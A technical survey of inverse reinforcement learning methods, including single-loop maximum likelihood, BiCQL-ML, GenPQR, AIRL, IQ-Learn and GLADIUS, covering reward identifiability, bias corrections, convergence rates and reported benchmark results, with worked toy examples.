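The policy can lag behind the reward, so that step 3 compares the demonstrator with an outdated policy. If the reward were fixed, each round would shrink the error in the Q-values by a factor of γ. Each change to the reward adds an error of at most a fixed multiple of the change's size. The accumulated error is therefore at most 1/(1 − γ) times the most that one reward step can add, which is five times for γ = 0.8 and 100 times for γ = 0.99. Small reward steps limit this error, and Zeng and colleagues prove that the algorithm approaches a point where the gradient is zero, even for non-linear rewards.

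They also say that their likelihood problem has a single peak for linear rewards. This is true of the expected likelihood, but not always of the likelihood of a finite log of demonstrations. Their "maximum likelihood" algorithm avoids this problem because step 3 follows the min-max gradient. When the demonstrations are fixed and transitions are random, chance outcomes will therefore mislead it, as they do min-max IRL.

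Zeng and colleagues tested the algorithm on simulated robots with one demonstrated trajectory per task. One version learned a reward that depends only on the state, and the other learned a reward that depends on both the state and the action. The strongest competitor, f-IRL, searches for a reward whose policy visits the same states as the demonstrator.

| Task | Behavioural cloning | f-IRL | Single loop, states only | Single loop, states and actions | Demonstrator |
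|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 20 | 3,075 | 3,090 | 3,122 | 3,593 |
| HalfCheetah | −2 | 4,376 | 4,473 | 4,087 | 5,098 |
| Walker | −14 | 4,464 | 4,380 | 4,505 | 5,344 |
| Ant | 760 | 4,572 | 4,675 | 4,984 | 5,926 |
| Humanoid | 78 | 5,244 | 5,390 | 5,241 | 5,351 |

The better of the two versions beat f-IRL by 1 to 9 percent, but the other did worse than f-IRL in three of the five tasks. The methods that trained in the simulator all did far better than behavioural cloning, which learned only from the one trajectory.

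The advantage was larger when the reward had to transfer. Zeng and colleagues learned a reward from one simulated ant and used it to train a disabled one. The states-only version scored 188, against 156 for f-IRL and −1 for IQ-Learn. Training on the true reward scored 320, so the best result with an inferred reward was more than 40 percent lower.

### Working from a fixed log

The single-loop algorithm has to run its own policy in the environment, which rules it out for uses such as medical treatment. *When Demonstrations Meet Generative World Models* (Zeng and colleagues, 2023) extended it to fixed logs. According to *BiCQL-ML* (Park, 2025), the extension first learns a model of the transitions from the log and then runs the policy inside that model. It adds a penalty to the reward where the log contains little data, to stop the policy from exploiting errors in the model.

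Luck has a different effect if the observer estimates the transitions from the demonstrations themselves. In the ten runs with six successes out of six, the observer would estimate that crossing always works. Min-max IRL and maximum likelihood then both give a w of 0.41, because both use a success rate inflated by luck.

Park tries to avoid both the transition model and the separate policy. BiCQL-ML alternates between fitting Q-values to the current reward and fitting the reward to the current Q-values. The second step solves the soft Bellman equation for the reward and fits r(s, a) to Q(s, a) − γ log Σ exp Q(s′, a′). Park fits the reward this way because the likelihood depends on the reward only through the Q-values, so its gradient with respect to the reward is zero while the Q-values are held fixed.

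The first step includes a penalty on high Q-values for actions that are rare in the log. For each logged action, the penalty is

log Σ exp Q(s, a′) − Q(s, a)

which is exactly −log π(a | s) for a softmax policy with β = 1. This penalty is the only part of the updates that rewards agreement with the logged actions, since the reward regression simply follows the Q-values. In effect, BiCQL-ML clones the behaviour in the log and then works out a reward that is consistent with the clone. If the log mixes the demonstrator's actions with those of worse agents, it will imitate the mixture.

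Park reports better results than behavioural cloning and two other imitation methods on simulated robots. The theory is less convincing. The convergence proof assumes that the two steps together bring any two candidate rewards closer, which is most of what Park needs to prove. The optimality theorem requires every demonstrated action to have the highest Q-value in its state, but Park assumes a softmax demonstrator, which sometimes takes worse actions.

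## Recovering Q-values and rewards through imitation

Other methods explicitly split the problem into two stages, as BiCQL-ML does in effect. The first is behavioural cloning, which treats imitation as classification, with the state as the input and the demonstrator's action as the label. The second recovers values and rewards from the cloned policy.

This is possible because the softmax is easy to invert. For any two actions a and b in the same state,

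log π(a | s) − log π(b | s) = β [Q(s, a) − Q(s, b)]

Here Q is the soft Q-value if the demonstrator follows the maximum causal entropy model, and the optimal Q-value if the demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational. A cloned policy therefore determines every difference between Q-values in the same state, multiplied by β. It does not determine their overall level, because adding the same number to every Q-value in a state does not affect choices. From here on, the demonstrator follows the maximum causal entropy model and β is 1.

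### The log-policy as a reward

The simplest reward that fits a policy is log π(a | s), the member of the identified set whose soft value is zero in every state. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) proves that this reward suffices for comparing policies in the original environment, because the difference in value between any two policies is the same under log π as under the true reward.

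When β is 1, the animal in the two patches makes the better choice 67.9 percent of the time. Starting from the bare patch, a plan to keep trying to cross and then stay among the berries is worth 3.75 under the true reward, and a plan to stay put for ever is worth 0. If the observer instead uses the log-policy, learned with a classifier, as the reward, the first plan earns log 0.679 = −0.387 at every step, or −1.93 in total, and the second earns log 0.321 = −1.137 at every step, or −5.68 in total. The difference is again 3.75.

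### Hotz and Miller's inversion

Hotz and Miller (1993) used this inversion to avoid the inner loop of Rust's method, which solves the soft Bellman equation again for every guess at the reward. Sanghvi and colleagues set out the procedure for a reward with unknown weights:

1. Estimate the demonstrator's policy from the log, for example by counting how often it takes each action in each state.
2. For a candidate set of weights, compute the soft Q-values of an agent that takes one action and then follows the estimated policy for ever.
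3. Apply the softmax to these Q-values to get predicted choice probabilities.
4. Adjust the weights until the predictions fit the log, repeating steps 2 and 3 each time.

At the true weights, following the demonstrator's policy is optimal, so step 2 gives the right Q-values without any optimisation. Because the policy is fixed, these Q-values are also linear in the weights if the reward is a weighted sum of features. The observer can compute the expected future visits to each state once, then find the Q-values for each new guess of the weights with only a matrix multiplication.

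In the two-patch example, let w be the unknown reward for a step among the berries. Under the estimated policy, starting among the berries adds 1.25 berry steps, so the two patches differ in value by 1.25w. The predicted log odds of crossing are 0.8 × 0.75 × 1.25w = 0.75w. The observed log odds are 0.75, so w is 1. The gradient method in the previous section reached only 0.98 after four iterations, each of which required solving the soft Bellman equation.

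With a short log, errors in the estimated policy carry over into the Q-values. Aguirregabiria and Mira (2002) therefore repeat the procedure, each time replacing the estimated policy with the one predicted in the previous round. This converges to Rust's estimate if the first policy is close enough to the right one.

An observer who knows the reward of one action in each state doesn't need a list of features and can use the anchor-action proof as an estimation method. Kang describes a version that simulates an agent that always takes the anchor action, and sums −log π(anchor | s) along the agent's path to get the soft value of the starting state.

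Even the simulation is unnecessary for Harold Zurcher's buses. Replacing an engine has the same cost and consequences at any mileage, so the Q-value of replacing is the same for every bus. The soft value of a state is the Q-value of any action minus the log of that action's probability, so the value of a bus falls by as much as the log of its replacement probability rises. Rust's estimates put one unit of reward at about $746. A bus with a 3 percent monthly chance of engine replacement is therefore worth about $820 (log 3 units) less to Zurcher than one with a 1 percent chance.

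Logarithms cause trouble when an action is rare. If the data contain no replacements at some mileage, counting gives an estimated replacement probability of zero, whose logarithm is minus infinity. Smoothing the estimates avoids this but makes the recovered values depend on the amount of smoothing. In most problems the observer also needs the transition probabilities, and errors in those accumulate over a simulation that may run for 1/(1 − γ) steps or more.

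### A classifier and a few regressions

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* removes the need for a transition model. It also allows a more general kind of anchor. The observer picks a reference distribution μ over the actions in each state and specifies g(s), the average reward under that distribution. Putting all the weight on one action gives the usual anchor. Equal weights with g = 0 make the rewards in each state add up to zero. The method, Generalized Policy-to-Q-to-Reward (GenPQR), has four steps:

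1. Train a classifier to predict the action from the state, and let u(s, a) be the log of its predicted probability.
2. Start with Q = 0. For each logged transition from s to s′, compute the target u(s, a) − g(s) + γ Σ μ(a′ | s′) Q(s′, a′).
3. Fit a new Q to these targets by regression on the state and action, and repeat step 2 until Q settles.
4. Return the reward r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − m(s) + g(s), where m(s) is the average of Q(s, a) under μ.

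The resulting Q is the ordinary value of taking action a and then following μ, in a world where the reward is u − g. To see why step 4 works, write out Q. The terms in g cancel, leaving

r(s, a) = u(s, a) − m(s) + γ E[m(s′)]

This is the log-policy plus a shaping term with potential −m, so it fits the demonstrator's behaviour. Its average under μ is m(s) − m(s) + g(s) = g(s), as required. An observer who changes the normalisation can keep the classifier and redo only the regressions.

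The experiments compare GenPQR with DeepPQR, which Geng and colleagues introduced in 2020. DeepPQR learns the anchor's value only from transitions in which the demonstrator took the anchor action. Both methods started from the same policy, estimated by adversarial IRL (described below). The simulated environment had continuous states, deterministic transitions and an anchor with zero reward. The table gives averages over 100 runs.

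| Trajectories | Anchor observations | Squared error, DeepPQR | Squared error, GenPQR | Correlation with true reward, DeepPQR | Correlation with true reward, GenPQR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 311 | 2.60 | 0.91 | 0.46 | 0.66 |
| 1,000 | 1,559 | 1.48 | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| 2,500 | 6,280 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.73 |

GenPQR's advantage is largest when the anchor action is rare, and mostly disappears when it is common. With 40 actions, the number of anchor observations fell to about 800. DeepPQR's error then rose above 4, while GenPQR's stayed below 0.5. GenPQR's error stayed low because its regression uses transitions from all actions, which helps only if similar actions have similar consequences. If the regression treated each action separately, the anchor's value would again depend only on the anchor observations.

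Another experiment used the more general normalisation. The observer had two logs from the same demonstrator, one with only states and actions and the other with only states and noisy rewards. The second log gives the average reward in each state under the demonstrator's policy, which can serve as g, with that policy as μ. With 5,000 trajectories in the second log, the squared error was 0.21, compared with 0.44 for GenPQR with an ordinary anchor. With 100 trajectories, there was no clear improvement. Hospital records could have this form if one database listed treatments and another listed only outcomes, though both would have to come from doctors who chose treatments in the same way.

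Repeated regression can increase the error, however. In an example from Kang, there are two states and no rewards, so both states have a true value of zero. State 1 always leads to state 2, and state 2 always leads back to itself. The regression has a single feature, which forces the estimated value of state 2 to be twice that of state 1, and 99 percent of the data come from state 1. Suppose γ is 0.99 and the current estimates are 1 and 2. The next target is then 0.99 × 2 = 1.98 for both states, and the best fit gives state 1 a value of 1.94. Each round nearly doubles the error, even though the regression could represent the true values of zero. The guarantee for GenPQR excludes this case by assuming that the regression can nearly represent every target it has to fit.

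### Generative adversarial imitation learning

Behavioural cloning learns only from states the demonstrator visited. A small mistake can take the cloned policy into an unfamiliar state, where it may make a larger one. If the observer can run policies in the environment, it can train a policy to visit the same states as the demonstrator and choose the same actions there.

Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Ho and Ermon introduced in 2016, does this by matching occupancies. The occupancy d(s, a) of a policy is the discounted share of time it spends in state s taking action a. GAIL trains two models in turn. A discriminator D(s, a) learns to distinguish the demonstrator's state-action pairs from the policy's, and the policy learns to produce pairs that the discriminator classes as the demonstrator's. For a fixed policy, the best discriminator satisfies

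log [D / (1 − D)] = log [d_demonstrator(s, a) / d_policy(s, a)]

With this discriminator, training the policy minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two occupancies, which is zero only when they match.

The method outputs a policy. During training, the policy uses the discriminator as a reward, but the discriminator measures only how the policy's behaviour still differs from the demonstrator's. If the demonstrator visits a state-action pair twice as often as the policy does, the log ratio there is log 2. Once the policy matches the demonstrator, the log ratio is zero everywhere and contains no information about what the demonstrator wants.

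### Adversarial IRL

Fu, Luo and Levine designed adversarial IRL (AIRL) to keep a reward at the end of this kind of training. They gave the discriminator a fixed form:

D(s, a, s′) = exp f(s, a, s′) / [exp f(s, a, s′) + π(a | s)]

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

Here π is the policy in training, g is meant to be the reward and h the potential. The discriminator learns g and h by classifying transitions. The policy then trains on log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to f − log π(a | s). The second term averages to the policy's entropy over the policy's actions, so the policy solves an ordinary entropy-regularised problem with reward f.

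Kang works out what happens if training succeeds perfectly. The policy then equals the demonstrator's, so no discriminator can do better than guess, and D is 1/2 everywhere. That requires exp f = π(a | s), or

f(s, a, s′) = log π(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

So the ideal f is the demonstrator's soft advantage, the amount by which an action's Q-value exceeds the soft value of the state. A classifier trained on the log gives the same quantity without adversarial training. The advantage combines immediate reward with future value, and every reward in the identified set is consistent with it.

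To get a reward out of f, the observer needs the split into g and h to be unique. Kang shows that it is, up to a constant, under four conditions:

1. The true reward depends only on the state, and so does g.
2. Transitions are deterministic.
3. Every state can follow some other state or itself, and chains of links connect all the states, as in the earlier result on state-only rewards.
4. Training reaches the ideal solution exactly.

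Under these conditions, log π(a | s) = r(s) + γV(s′) − V(s), so g = r and h = V is one solution. For any other solution, let Δ be the difference between h and V. Subtracting one equation from the other gives

g(s) − r(s) = Δ(s) − γΔ(s′)

The left-hand side does not depend on the action, so Δ must be the same in all the states the agent can choose between from s. Because the links connect all the states, Δ is a constant c everywhere. Then g = r + (1 − γ)c, which is the true reward plus a constant.

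Without the first condition, the observer could choose any h and adjust g(s, a) to compensate. The chequerboard described earlier violates the third. The animal in the two patches violates the second, so no ideal solution exists. When it tries to cross from the bare patch and fails, it remains there, just as when it stays. The formula gives both transitions the same f, g(bare) + γh(bare) − h(bare), but an ideal solution would require values of −0.39 and −1.14.

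Zhan, Wu and colleagues (2024) fix this by replacing h(s′) with its expected value under a learned transition model. The reward is then unique, up to a constant, if the earlier condition for identifying a state-only reward under random transitions holds. The animal example meets this condition, so the repaired method, if trained perfectly, would recover the difference of 1 between the patches.

Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain (2025), in *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL*, call the adversarial approach "inherently myopic", citing Cao and colleagues. This repeats the mistake illustrated by the fork example. The ideal f includes the value of the next state, so planning affects it. The actual problems are that f depends on a chance outcome when its target does not, and that inferring a reward from an advantage requires further assumptions.

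A defender of AIRL can reply that the method was built for transfer under these assumptions. By Kang's own account, Fu, Luo and Levine put potential shaping into the discriminator so that h would absorb what is specific to the environment and g could be used elsewhere. Every method that uses only behaviour needs some extra assumption to identify a reward, and an anchor action is one such assumption. AIRL's assumptions are reasonable for a simulated robot that has to reach a place, where physics is nearly deterministic and no action has an obvious known reward, but poor for a doctor choosing treatments with uncertain effects and costs of their own.

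This reply supports the assumptions more than the adversarial training. With deterministic transitions, g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s) = log π(a | s) is a linear equation in g and h, so an observer with a good cloned policy could fit it by ordinary regression and get the same reward. Adversarial training adds practice in the environment, which can give a better policy when demonstrations are few. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* uses AIRL to get a policy in its comparison with DeepPQR, giving that policy to both methods as input without using AIRL's reward.

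### IQ-Learn

IQ-Learn, which Garg and colleagues introduced in 2021, needs neither a discriminator nor a separate policy. It trains a single function Q(s, a). The softmax of Q is the policy, and the soft Bellman equation run backwards gives the reward:

r_Q(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ E[V_Q(s′)], where V_Q(s) = log Σ exp Q(s, a)

Any Q therefore comes with a reward under which it is the correct soft Q-function. Training maximises

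(average r_Q over the demonstrator's behaviour) − (1 − γ) × (average V_Q over starting states) − (penalty on large rewards)

The penalty is usually proportional to the average squared reward. Without it, IQ-Learn maximises the same likelihood as behavioural cloning, except that it gives later choices less weight. This is because the first two terms, which look like a comparison between the demonstrator's return and the best possible one, reduce to a discounted log-likelihood. Along a path, the discounted sum of Q(s, a) − γV_Q(s′), minus the starting value, telescopes into the discounted sum of Q(s, a) − V_Q(s), and each Q(s, a) − V_Q(s) equals log π(a | s) under the softmax policy.

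Adding any function of the state to Q therefore leaves the first two terms unchanged, as Kang also shows directly. Only the penalty distinguishes between the rewards that fit, and it favours small ones whether or not the demonstrator's true rewards are small. IQ-Learn outputs a policy and one reward from the identified set, or a reward near that set if the penalty is heavy enough to distort the policy.

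| Method | Input | What it optimises | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | Logged states and actions | Likelihood of the actions | Policy, and therefore the advantage |
| GAIL | Demonstrations and access to the environment | Match between the two occupancies | Policy |
| AIRL | Demonstrations and access to the environment | Discriminator and policy in turn | Policy and advantage; a reward under the four conditions |
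| IQ-Learn | Logged transitions | Likelihood of the actions, minus a penalty on large rewards | Policy and one of the rewards that fit |

The choice of reward matters when the environment changes. In the earlier two-state world, the same cloned policy leads to different predictions depending on how we pick the reward. The table shows how often the demonstrator would stay in state 1 after the switch in that state breaks.

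| What picks the reward | Predicted probability of staying |
|---|---|
| Staying has zero reward | 99.6% |
| The log-policy itself | 80% |
| Rewards average zero in each state | 77% |
| Smallest average squared reward | 73% |
| Switching has zero reward | 72% |

IQ-Learn would approach the fourth row with a very light penalty and a long log. AIRL has no row because no state-only reward fits this demonstrator.

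### The double-sampling bias

An observer who knows a true anchor reward still has to enforce the Bellman equation at the anchor action. GenPQR does so by repeated regression, which can diverge. An alternative is to minimise the Bellman error directly, that is, the squared difference between Q(s, a) and r(s, a) + γE[V(s′)]. The log usually contains only one next state for each visit to s, so the obvious shortcut is to put that state's value in place of the expectation. The average of the resulting squared error is

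E[(r + γV(s′) − Q)²] = (r + γE[V(s′)] − Q)² + γ² Var[V(s′)]

The last term is the double-sampling bias. It comes from the randomness of the transitions, so it does not shrink as the log grows. It also depends on Q through V, so minimising the sum favours Q-functions that give similar values to the possible next states.

The animal's soft values are 5.68 in the bare patch and 6.93 in the berry patch. Crossing succeeds 75 percent of the time, so the variance of the next value is 0.29 and the bias is 0.19. If the observer knows the reward for trying to cross from each patch, has the exact choice probabilities, and gives both patches equal weight, minimising the single-sample error puts the berry patch only 1.00 above the bare patch instead of the true 1.25, even with unlimited data.

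Sampling two independent next states from the same state and action would remove the bias, because the observer could multiply the two errors instead of squaring one. A simulator can provide both samples, and a long log with few states can too, but in a log with continuous states the same state and action hardly ever occur twice.

### GLADIUS

GLADIUS, the method of Kang and colleagues, estimates the bias and subtracts it. It trains a second function ζ(s, a) to predict V(s′) from the state and action. The best prediction is E[V(s′)], and its average squared error is exactly the variance in the bias term. For each logged transition, the loss for Q is

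−log π(a | s) + [(r + γV(s′) − Q(s, a))² − γ²(V(s′) − ζ(s, a))²]

where π is the softmax of Q, and the part in square brackets applies only if a is the anchor action, whose reward r is known. The first term is the behavioural cloning loss, which determines the differences between Q-values within each state. The bracket determines their level. Training repeats two steps:

1. Adjust ζ to predict V(s′) better, keeping Q fixed.
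2. Adjust Q to reduce the loss, keeping ζ fixed.

The last step computes the reward as Q(s, a) − γζ(s, a), so ζ also takes the place of a transition model. If transitions are deterministic, there is no variance to subtract, so the first step is unnecessary.

The correction works only if ζ generalises. A network flexible enough to memorise V(s′) for every logged transition would leave no error to subtract, and the full bias would return. In effect, ζ uses transitions from similar states in place of the missing second sample.

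### GLADIUS on simulated buses

Kang and colleagues tested GLADIUS on a simulated version of the bus problem, with mileage from 1 to 20 and γ = 0.95. Maintenance costs 1 per unit of mileage, and a new engine costs 5. Each trajectory follows one bus for 100 periods. The table shows the average percentage error in the inferred rewards, weighted by how often the demonstrator made each choice.

| Trajectories | Rust's method | ML-IRL | GLADIUS | SAmQ | IQ-Learn | Behavioural cloning |
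|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3.62 | 3.62 | 3.44 | 4.92 | 114 | 81 |
| 1,000 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.52 | 1.55 | 113 | 72 |
| 5,000 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.12 | – | 119 | 46 |

Rust's method and ML-IRL, the offline method of Zeng and colleagues, were given the true transition probabilities and the fact that maintenance costs rise linearly with mileage. SAmQ, which groups similar states to simplify planning, ran out of memory on the largest logs.

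GLADIUS surprisingly beat two methods that were given much more information about the problem. Kang and colleagues attribute this to the uneven data, since most logged buses have low mileage. But GLADIUS also had the advantage of being given the anchor's reward, and here the anchor is replacement. In the detailed results for 50 trajectories, 443 of the 1,000 test decisions were replacements. GLADIUS put their reward within 0.002 of the true −5, while Rust's method had to estimate it and got −4.81.

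On the maintenance decisions in that run, which both methods had to infer, GLADIUS had an average error of 6.2 percent and Rust's method 3.5 percent. Nearly all of the error in Rust's method was in the scale of its estimates. Multiplying them by the factor that makes the replacement cost right would reduce the maintenance error to 0.3 percent. With 1,000 trajectories, GLADIUS was more accurate on maintenance too, with an error of about 0.5 percent against 1.2 percent. Overall, it is a useful result that GLADIUS comes close to the older methods without being given the transitions, as they were.

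IQ-Learn and behavioural cloning have very large errors for a similar reason. Neither method uses the known replacement cost, so either could have found the right reward only by luck. Hotz and Miller's inversion, which combines a cloned policy with that cost, would have been a more informative comparison.

GLADIUS's advantage is clearest in large problems. Kang and colleagues added irrelevant variables to the state, each with about 20 possible values, without marking them as irrelevant. With 1,000 trajectories, GLADIUS's error rose from 1.2 percent with two of these variables to 6.1 percent with 20 and 11.4 percent with 100. SAmQ's error was 1.8 percent with two and 2.8 percent with five, and it could not run with 20. Rust's method would need a table with more than 10¹³ entries for only ten of these variables.

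At a mileage of 10, where the true maintenance reward is −10, GLADIUS estimated −13.7 from 50 trajectories, while Rust's method, helped by the correct linear form, estimated −9.7. GLADIUS's error barely affects the frequency-weighted score because the demonstrator almost never let a bus get that far. But it would matter for predicting what happens if new engines become scarce and buses have to run longer.

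### When a reward is worth more than a clone

If the aim is only to act like the demonstrator, inferring a reward adds work and may add error. Kang and colleagues note that every solution to their problem also solves the behavioural cloning problem, but not the other way round. They compared the methods on three standard control tasks. With 15 demonstrations of Lunar Lander, GLADIUS scored 106.1 percent of the demonstrator's return, IQ-Learn 106.5 percent and behavioural cloning 107.4 percent. All three matched the demonstrator exactly at balancing a pole. Kang and colleagues conclude that cloning is consistently better, but this slightly overstates their results, because GLADIUS did best on Lunar Lander with one or three demonstrations and most of the gaps are small compared with the variation between episodes. On the robot tasks in the previous section, where the observer had one demonstration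 and could practise in a simulator, cloning did far worse than methods that inferred a reward.

A clone is also enough to compare policies in the original environment, since the log-policy, used as a reward, gives the right differences in value. An observer can also use it to predict the response to some changes. Suppose every attempt to cross now costs the animal 1. The clone's behaviour would stay the same, but the observer can subtract 1 from the log-policy for each attempt and plan again. From the bare patch, crossing to the berries and staying there is then worth 2.5 more than never trying, both under this adjusted log-policy and under the true reward with the same penalty. This works if the transitions and the discount factor stay the same, because the two rewards then still differ by a shaping term. The observer must also know β to put the penalty in the same units as the log-policy.

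The observer needs an identified reward when the transitions or the discount factor change, or when they want to interpret the rewards themselves. In these cases, the anchor or other normalisation has to be true of the demonstrator, as the broken switch example showed.

*Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* uses traffic to illustrate that even the true reward is not enough to answer some questions. A policy learned from past trips can predict tomorrow's routes, but predicting how one driver would respond to a closed road requires a reward that holds whether the road is open or closed. When a road closes for everyone, traffic on other roads increases and travel times change, so the observer also needs a model of how drivers affect one another.

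## How fast estimates converge

Four gradient steps on the berry reward took the observer from 0 to 0.98, close to the true value of 1. This worked for three reasons. The steps settled down, the log was long enough to give exact averages, and only the true reward fitted them, because the observer already knew that the bare patch was worth nothing. Papers on IRL use "convergence" for all three: the optimiser reaching a solution, the error shrinking as data accumulate, and the limit being the true reward. A theorem about one of these rarely settles the others. (For samplers such as PolicyWalk, the mixing time takes the place of the optimiser's speed.)

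### Reaching a solution

The single-loop algorithm of Zeng and colleagues updates the policy and the reward once per round. They prove that the squared size of the likelihood's gradient, averaged over the rounds, falls below a tolerance ε after a number of rounds of order 1/ε². Making the gradient ten times smaller therefore takes about 10,000 times as many rounds. The observer must be able to compute the soft Q-values of the current policy and run that policy in the environment. The reward must also vary smoothly with its parameters and change slowly enough for the policy to keep up.

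A zero gradient is weak evidence of success if the reward is a neural network, because the algorithm may have stopped at a poor local optimum. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, the min-max loss that the algorithm in effect minimizes is convex, so any point with zero gradient is a global optimum.

*Convergence of a model-free entropy-regularized inverse reinforcement learning algorithm* (2024) analyses a similar single-loop method and counts samples from a simulator. About 1/ε² samples are enough to find a reward under which the demonstrator is within ε of optimal. About 1/ε⁴ are enough to bring the policy implied by that reward within ε of the demonstrator's in total variation distance. One would expect the fourth power because the demonstrator's shortfall in value is λ times the KL divergence between the two policies, and total variation is at most of the order of the square root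 of that divergence. Guaranteeing a policy distance of 0.1 therefore takes a shortfall of about 0.01.

GLADIUS, the method that corrects the double-sampling bias, has a global guarantee that also covers non-linear rewards. It rests on the Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) condition, which requires, for a loss f with minimum f\* and some positive constant c,

½ ‖∇f(θ)‖² ≥ c (f(θ) − f\*)

Wherever the loss f is above its minimum, ‖∇f‖² is at least 2c times the gap, so the optimiser cannot get stuck there. The loss need not be convex, and it can have many minimisers, like a curved valley with a level floor. Suppose the gradient changes at most L times as fast as the parameters. A gradient step of size 1/L then lowers the loss by at least ‖∇f‖²/(2L), which is at least c/L times the remaining gap. If c/L is 0.1, 44 steps close at least 99 percent of the gap.

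GLADIUS uses noisy gradients and shrinking steps, which slow this down. Kang gives a bound on the gap in the loss that falls as 1/T after T iterations, under these assumptions:

- The two networks can represent the true soft Q-values and the true expected next values exactly.
- Small changes to the parameters move the networks' predictions on the logged data in a well-behaved way, with no direction in which the response dies out.
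- The step sizes shrink at a suitable rate.

The usual way to meet the second condition with a neural network is to make it much larger than the dataset. But a network that large can memorise its training data, and GLADIUS's correction fails if the network ζ memorises the logged next states.

Sources give different convergence rates for GLADIUS. In *Gradients can train reward models*, the first version of the GLADIUS paper, Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain (2025) stated that the error in the Q-function falls as 1/T in the number of iterations T and as 1/√N in the number of samples N. In the June 2026 version, Kang and colleagues keep 1/√N but replace 1/T with T^(−1/4). Rawat and Rust give 1/T and 1/N.

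Kang's lecture note mostly reconciles these figures. The 1/T rate applies to the loss on the log, and the 1/N rate to a loss that behaves like a squared error. For the error in the Q-function, the rates are T^(−1/4) and 1/√N. Cutting the optimisation error tenfold takes ten times as many iterations at a rate of 1/T, but 10,000 times as many at T^(−1/4).

The limit is the true reward only if the anchor reward is true, as the identification theorems require.

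### Testing a unique limit

According to Park's theorem for BiCQL-ML, the estimated reward converges to a unique limit even without an anchor. The two-state world is a good test of this claim because rewards A and B both reproduce the observed policy there.

Suppose the log is unlimited and the algorithm starts at reward A. The soft Q-values of A have zero Bellman error, and their softmax is the observed policy, so they also minimise the first step's penalty, the negative log-likelihood of the logged actions. The first step therefore returns these Q-values, and the second step converts them back into A. Starting from B likewise returns B. Every reward in the identified set is a fixed point, so the prediction for a broken switch (80 percent staying under A, 62 percent under B) depends on the starting reward.

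A round leaves rewards A and B as far apart as before, so Park's assumption that each round brings candidate rewards closer together fails whenever the reward model can represent both. A narrower class of rewards can have a single fixed point, but then the observer has removed the ambiguity by choosing that class. Park also assumes that the demonstrations determine the best parameters "up to symmetry", and potential shaping is one such symmetry.

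### From 1/√n to 1/n

For a reward that is a weighted sum of features, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour proved in 2026 that min-max IRL converges faster than earlier bounds had shown. The observer has n independent trajectories of a task with a fixed end time. If the demonstrator follows the model, two measures of error fall as 1/n. One is a squared error in the reward weights. The other is the trajectory-level KL divergence, the average log ratio between the probability of the demonstrator's path under its own policy and under the fitted one. The transition probabilities cancel from this ratio, so the divergence adds up the mismatch in choices along the path. The fitted loss exceeds the best possible loss by λ times this divergence. Earlier bounds on that excess fell as 1/√n and grew with the square of the horizon.

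The faster rate comes from curvature. The min-max loss is J(w) − w · F, where J(w) is the soft value of the task and F the demonstrator's expected feature totals. The observer has only the averages F̂ from n trajectories, so the data tilt the loss without changing its shape. At the two minima, ∇J(ŵ) = F̂ and ∇J(w\*) = F. Subtracting gives, approximately,

H (ŵ − w\*) = F̂ − F

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of J. Averages over n trajectories are off by about 1/√n, so the weights are too, and their squared error is about 1/n. Near the bottom of a bowl, the loss rises with the square of the distance, so the excess loss is also about 1/n. A cruder argument, which only bounds how far the observed loss can be from the true one, gives 1/√n.

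Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour make "approximately" precise by showing that the loss's curvature cannot change too abruptly as the weights change. The theorem applies once n exceeds a threshold, which is higher when the loss is nearly flat in some direction.

This example uses the animal that makes one choice in the bare patch before the run ends. Reaching the berries is worth w, whose true value is 1. β is also 1, and attempts succeed 75 percent of the time. The last three rows below use the standard large-sample formulas, and "typical error" means one standard deviation.

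| | n = 100 | n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/√n | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 1/n | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Expected divergence, min-max IRL | 0.010 | 0.00010 |
| Typical error in w, min-max IRL | 0.41 | 0.041 |
| Typical error in w, maximum likelihood | 0.29 | 0.029 |

A hundred times as much data reduces a 1/√n bound tenfold and a 1/n bound a hundredfold. A 1/√n bound reaches 0.001 after a million trajectories, and a 1/n bound after a thousand. But the error in w still shrinks only tenfold with a hundred times as much data, because the 1/n bound is on the squared error. After 100 runs, the observer can predict the animal's choices very well but still be quite unsure how much it likes berries.

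Rates also leave out constants. A bound of 50/n is worse than one of 1/√n until n reaches 2,500.

### What the error norm leaves out

The squared error in the theorem is (ŵ − w\*)ᵀ H (ŵ − w\*), which scales each error by its effect on behaviour. If two sets of weights produce the same behaviour, the distance between them by this measure is zero.

Suppose the observer adds a second weight c, a reward for each attempt to cross. The log odds of trying are then 0.75w + c, which equals 0.75 both when w = 1 and c = 0 and when w = 5 and c = −3. The distance between these two rewards is therefore zero in the norm. If the success rate falls to 50 percent, however, the animal is predicted to try 62 percent of the time under the first reward and 38 percent under the second.

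Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour either exclude such cases by assuming that H is positive in every direction, or measure the error after treating rewards that produce the same behaviour as equivalent. The 1/n rate therefore applies to the part of the reward that can be inferred from behaviour.

A nearly flat direction satisfies the assumption but still allows large errors in the weights. Suppose attempts succeed 75 percent of the time in half the runs and 70 percent in the other half, and the observer knows which runs are which. The data then determine both weights, but even with maximum likelihood and 10,000 runs, the typical error in w is 0.85, about 30 times the error when w was the only unknown. The weighted squared error is still only about 2/n, or 0.0002. An observer who wants to transfer the reward should check the ordinary error in the weights, or the smallest eigenvalue of H, as well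 as the norm.

### A matching lower bound

No estimator can beat the 1/n rate in the worst case. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that, with d reward weights and large enough n, for every method there is some true reward for which the weighted squared error is at least a constant times λd/n with probability at least one half. This holds even if the observer already knows that the true weights lie in a tiny region. The bound applies to the hardest reward in that region, so a method can do better on a particular reward by luck or by guessing it.

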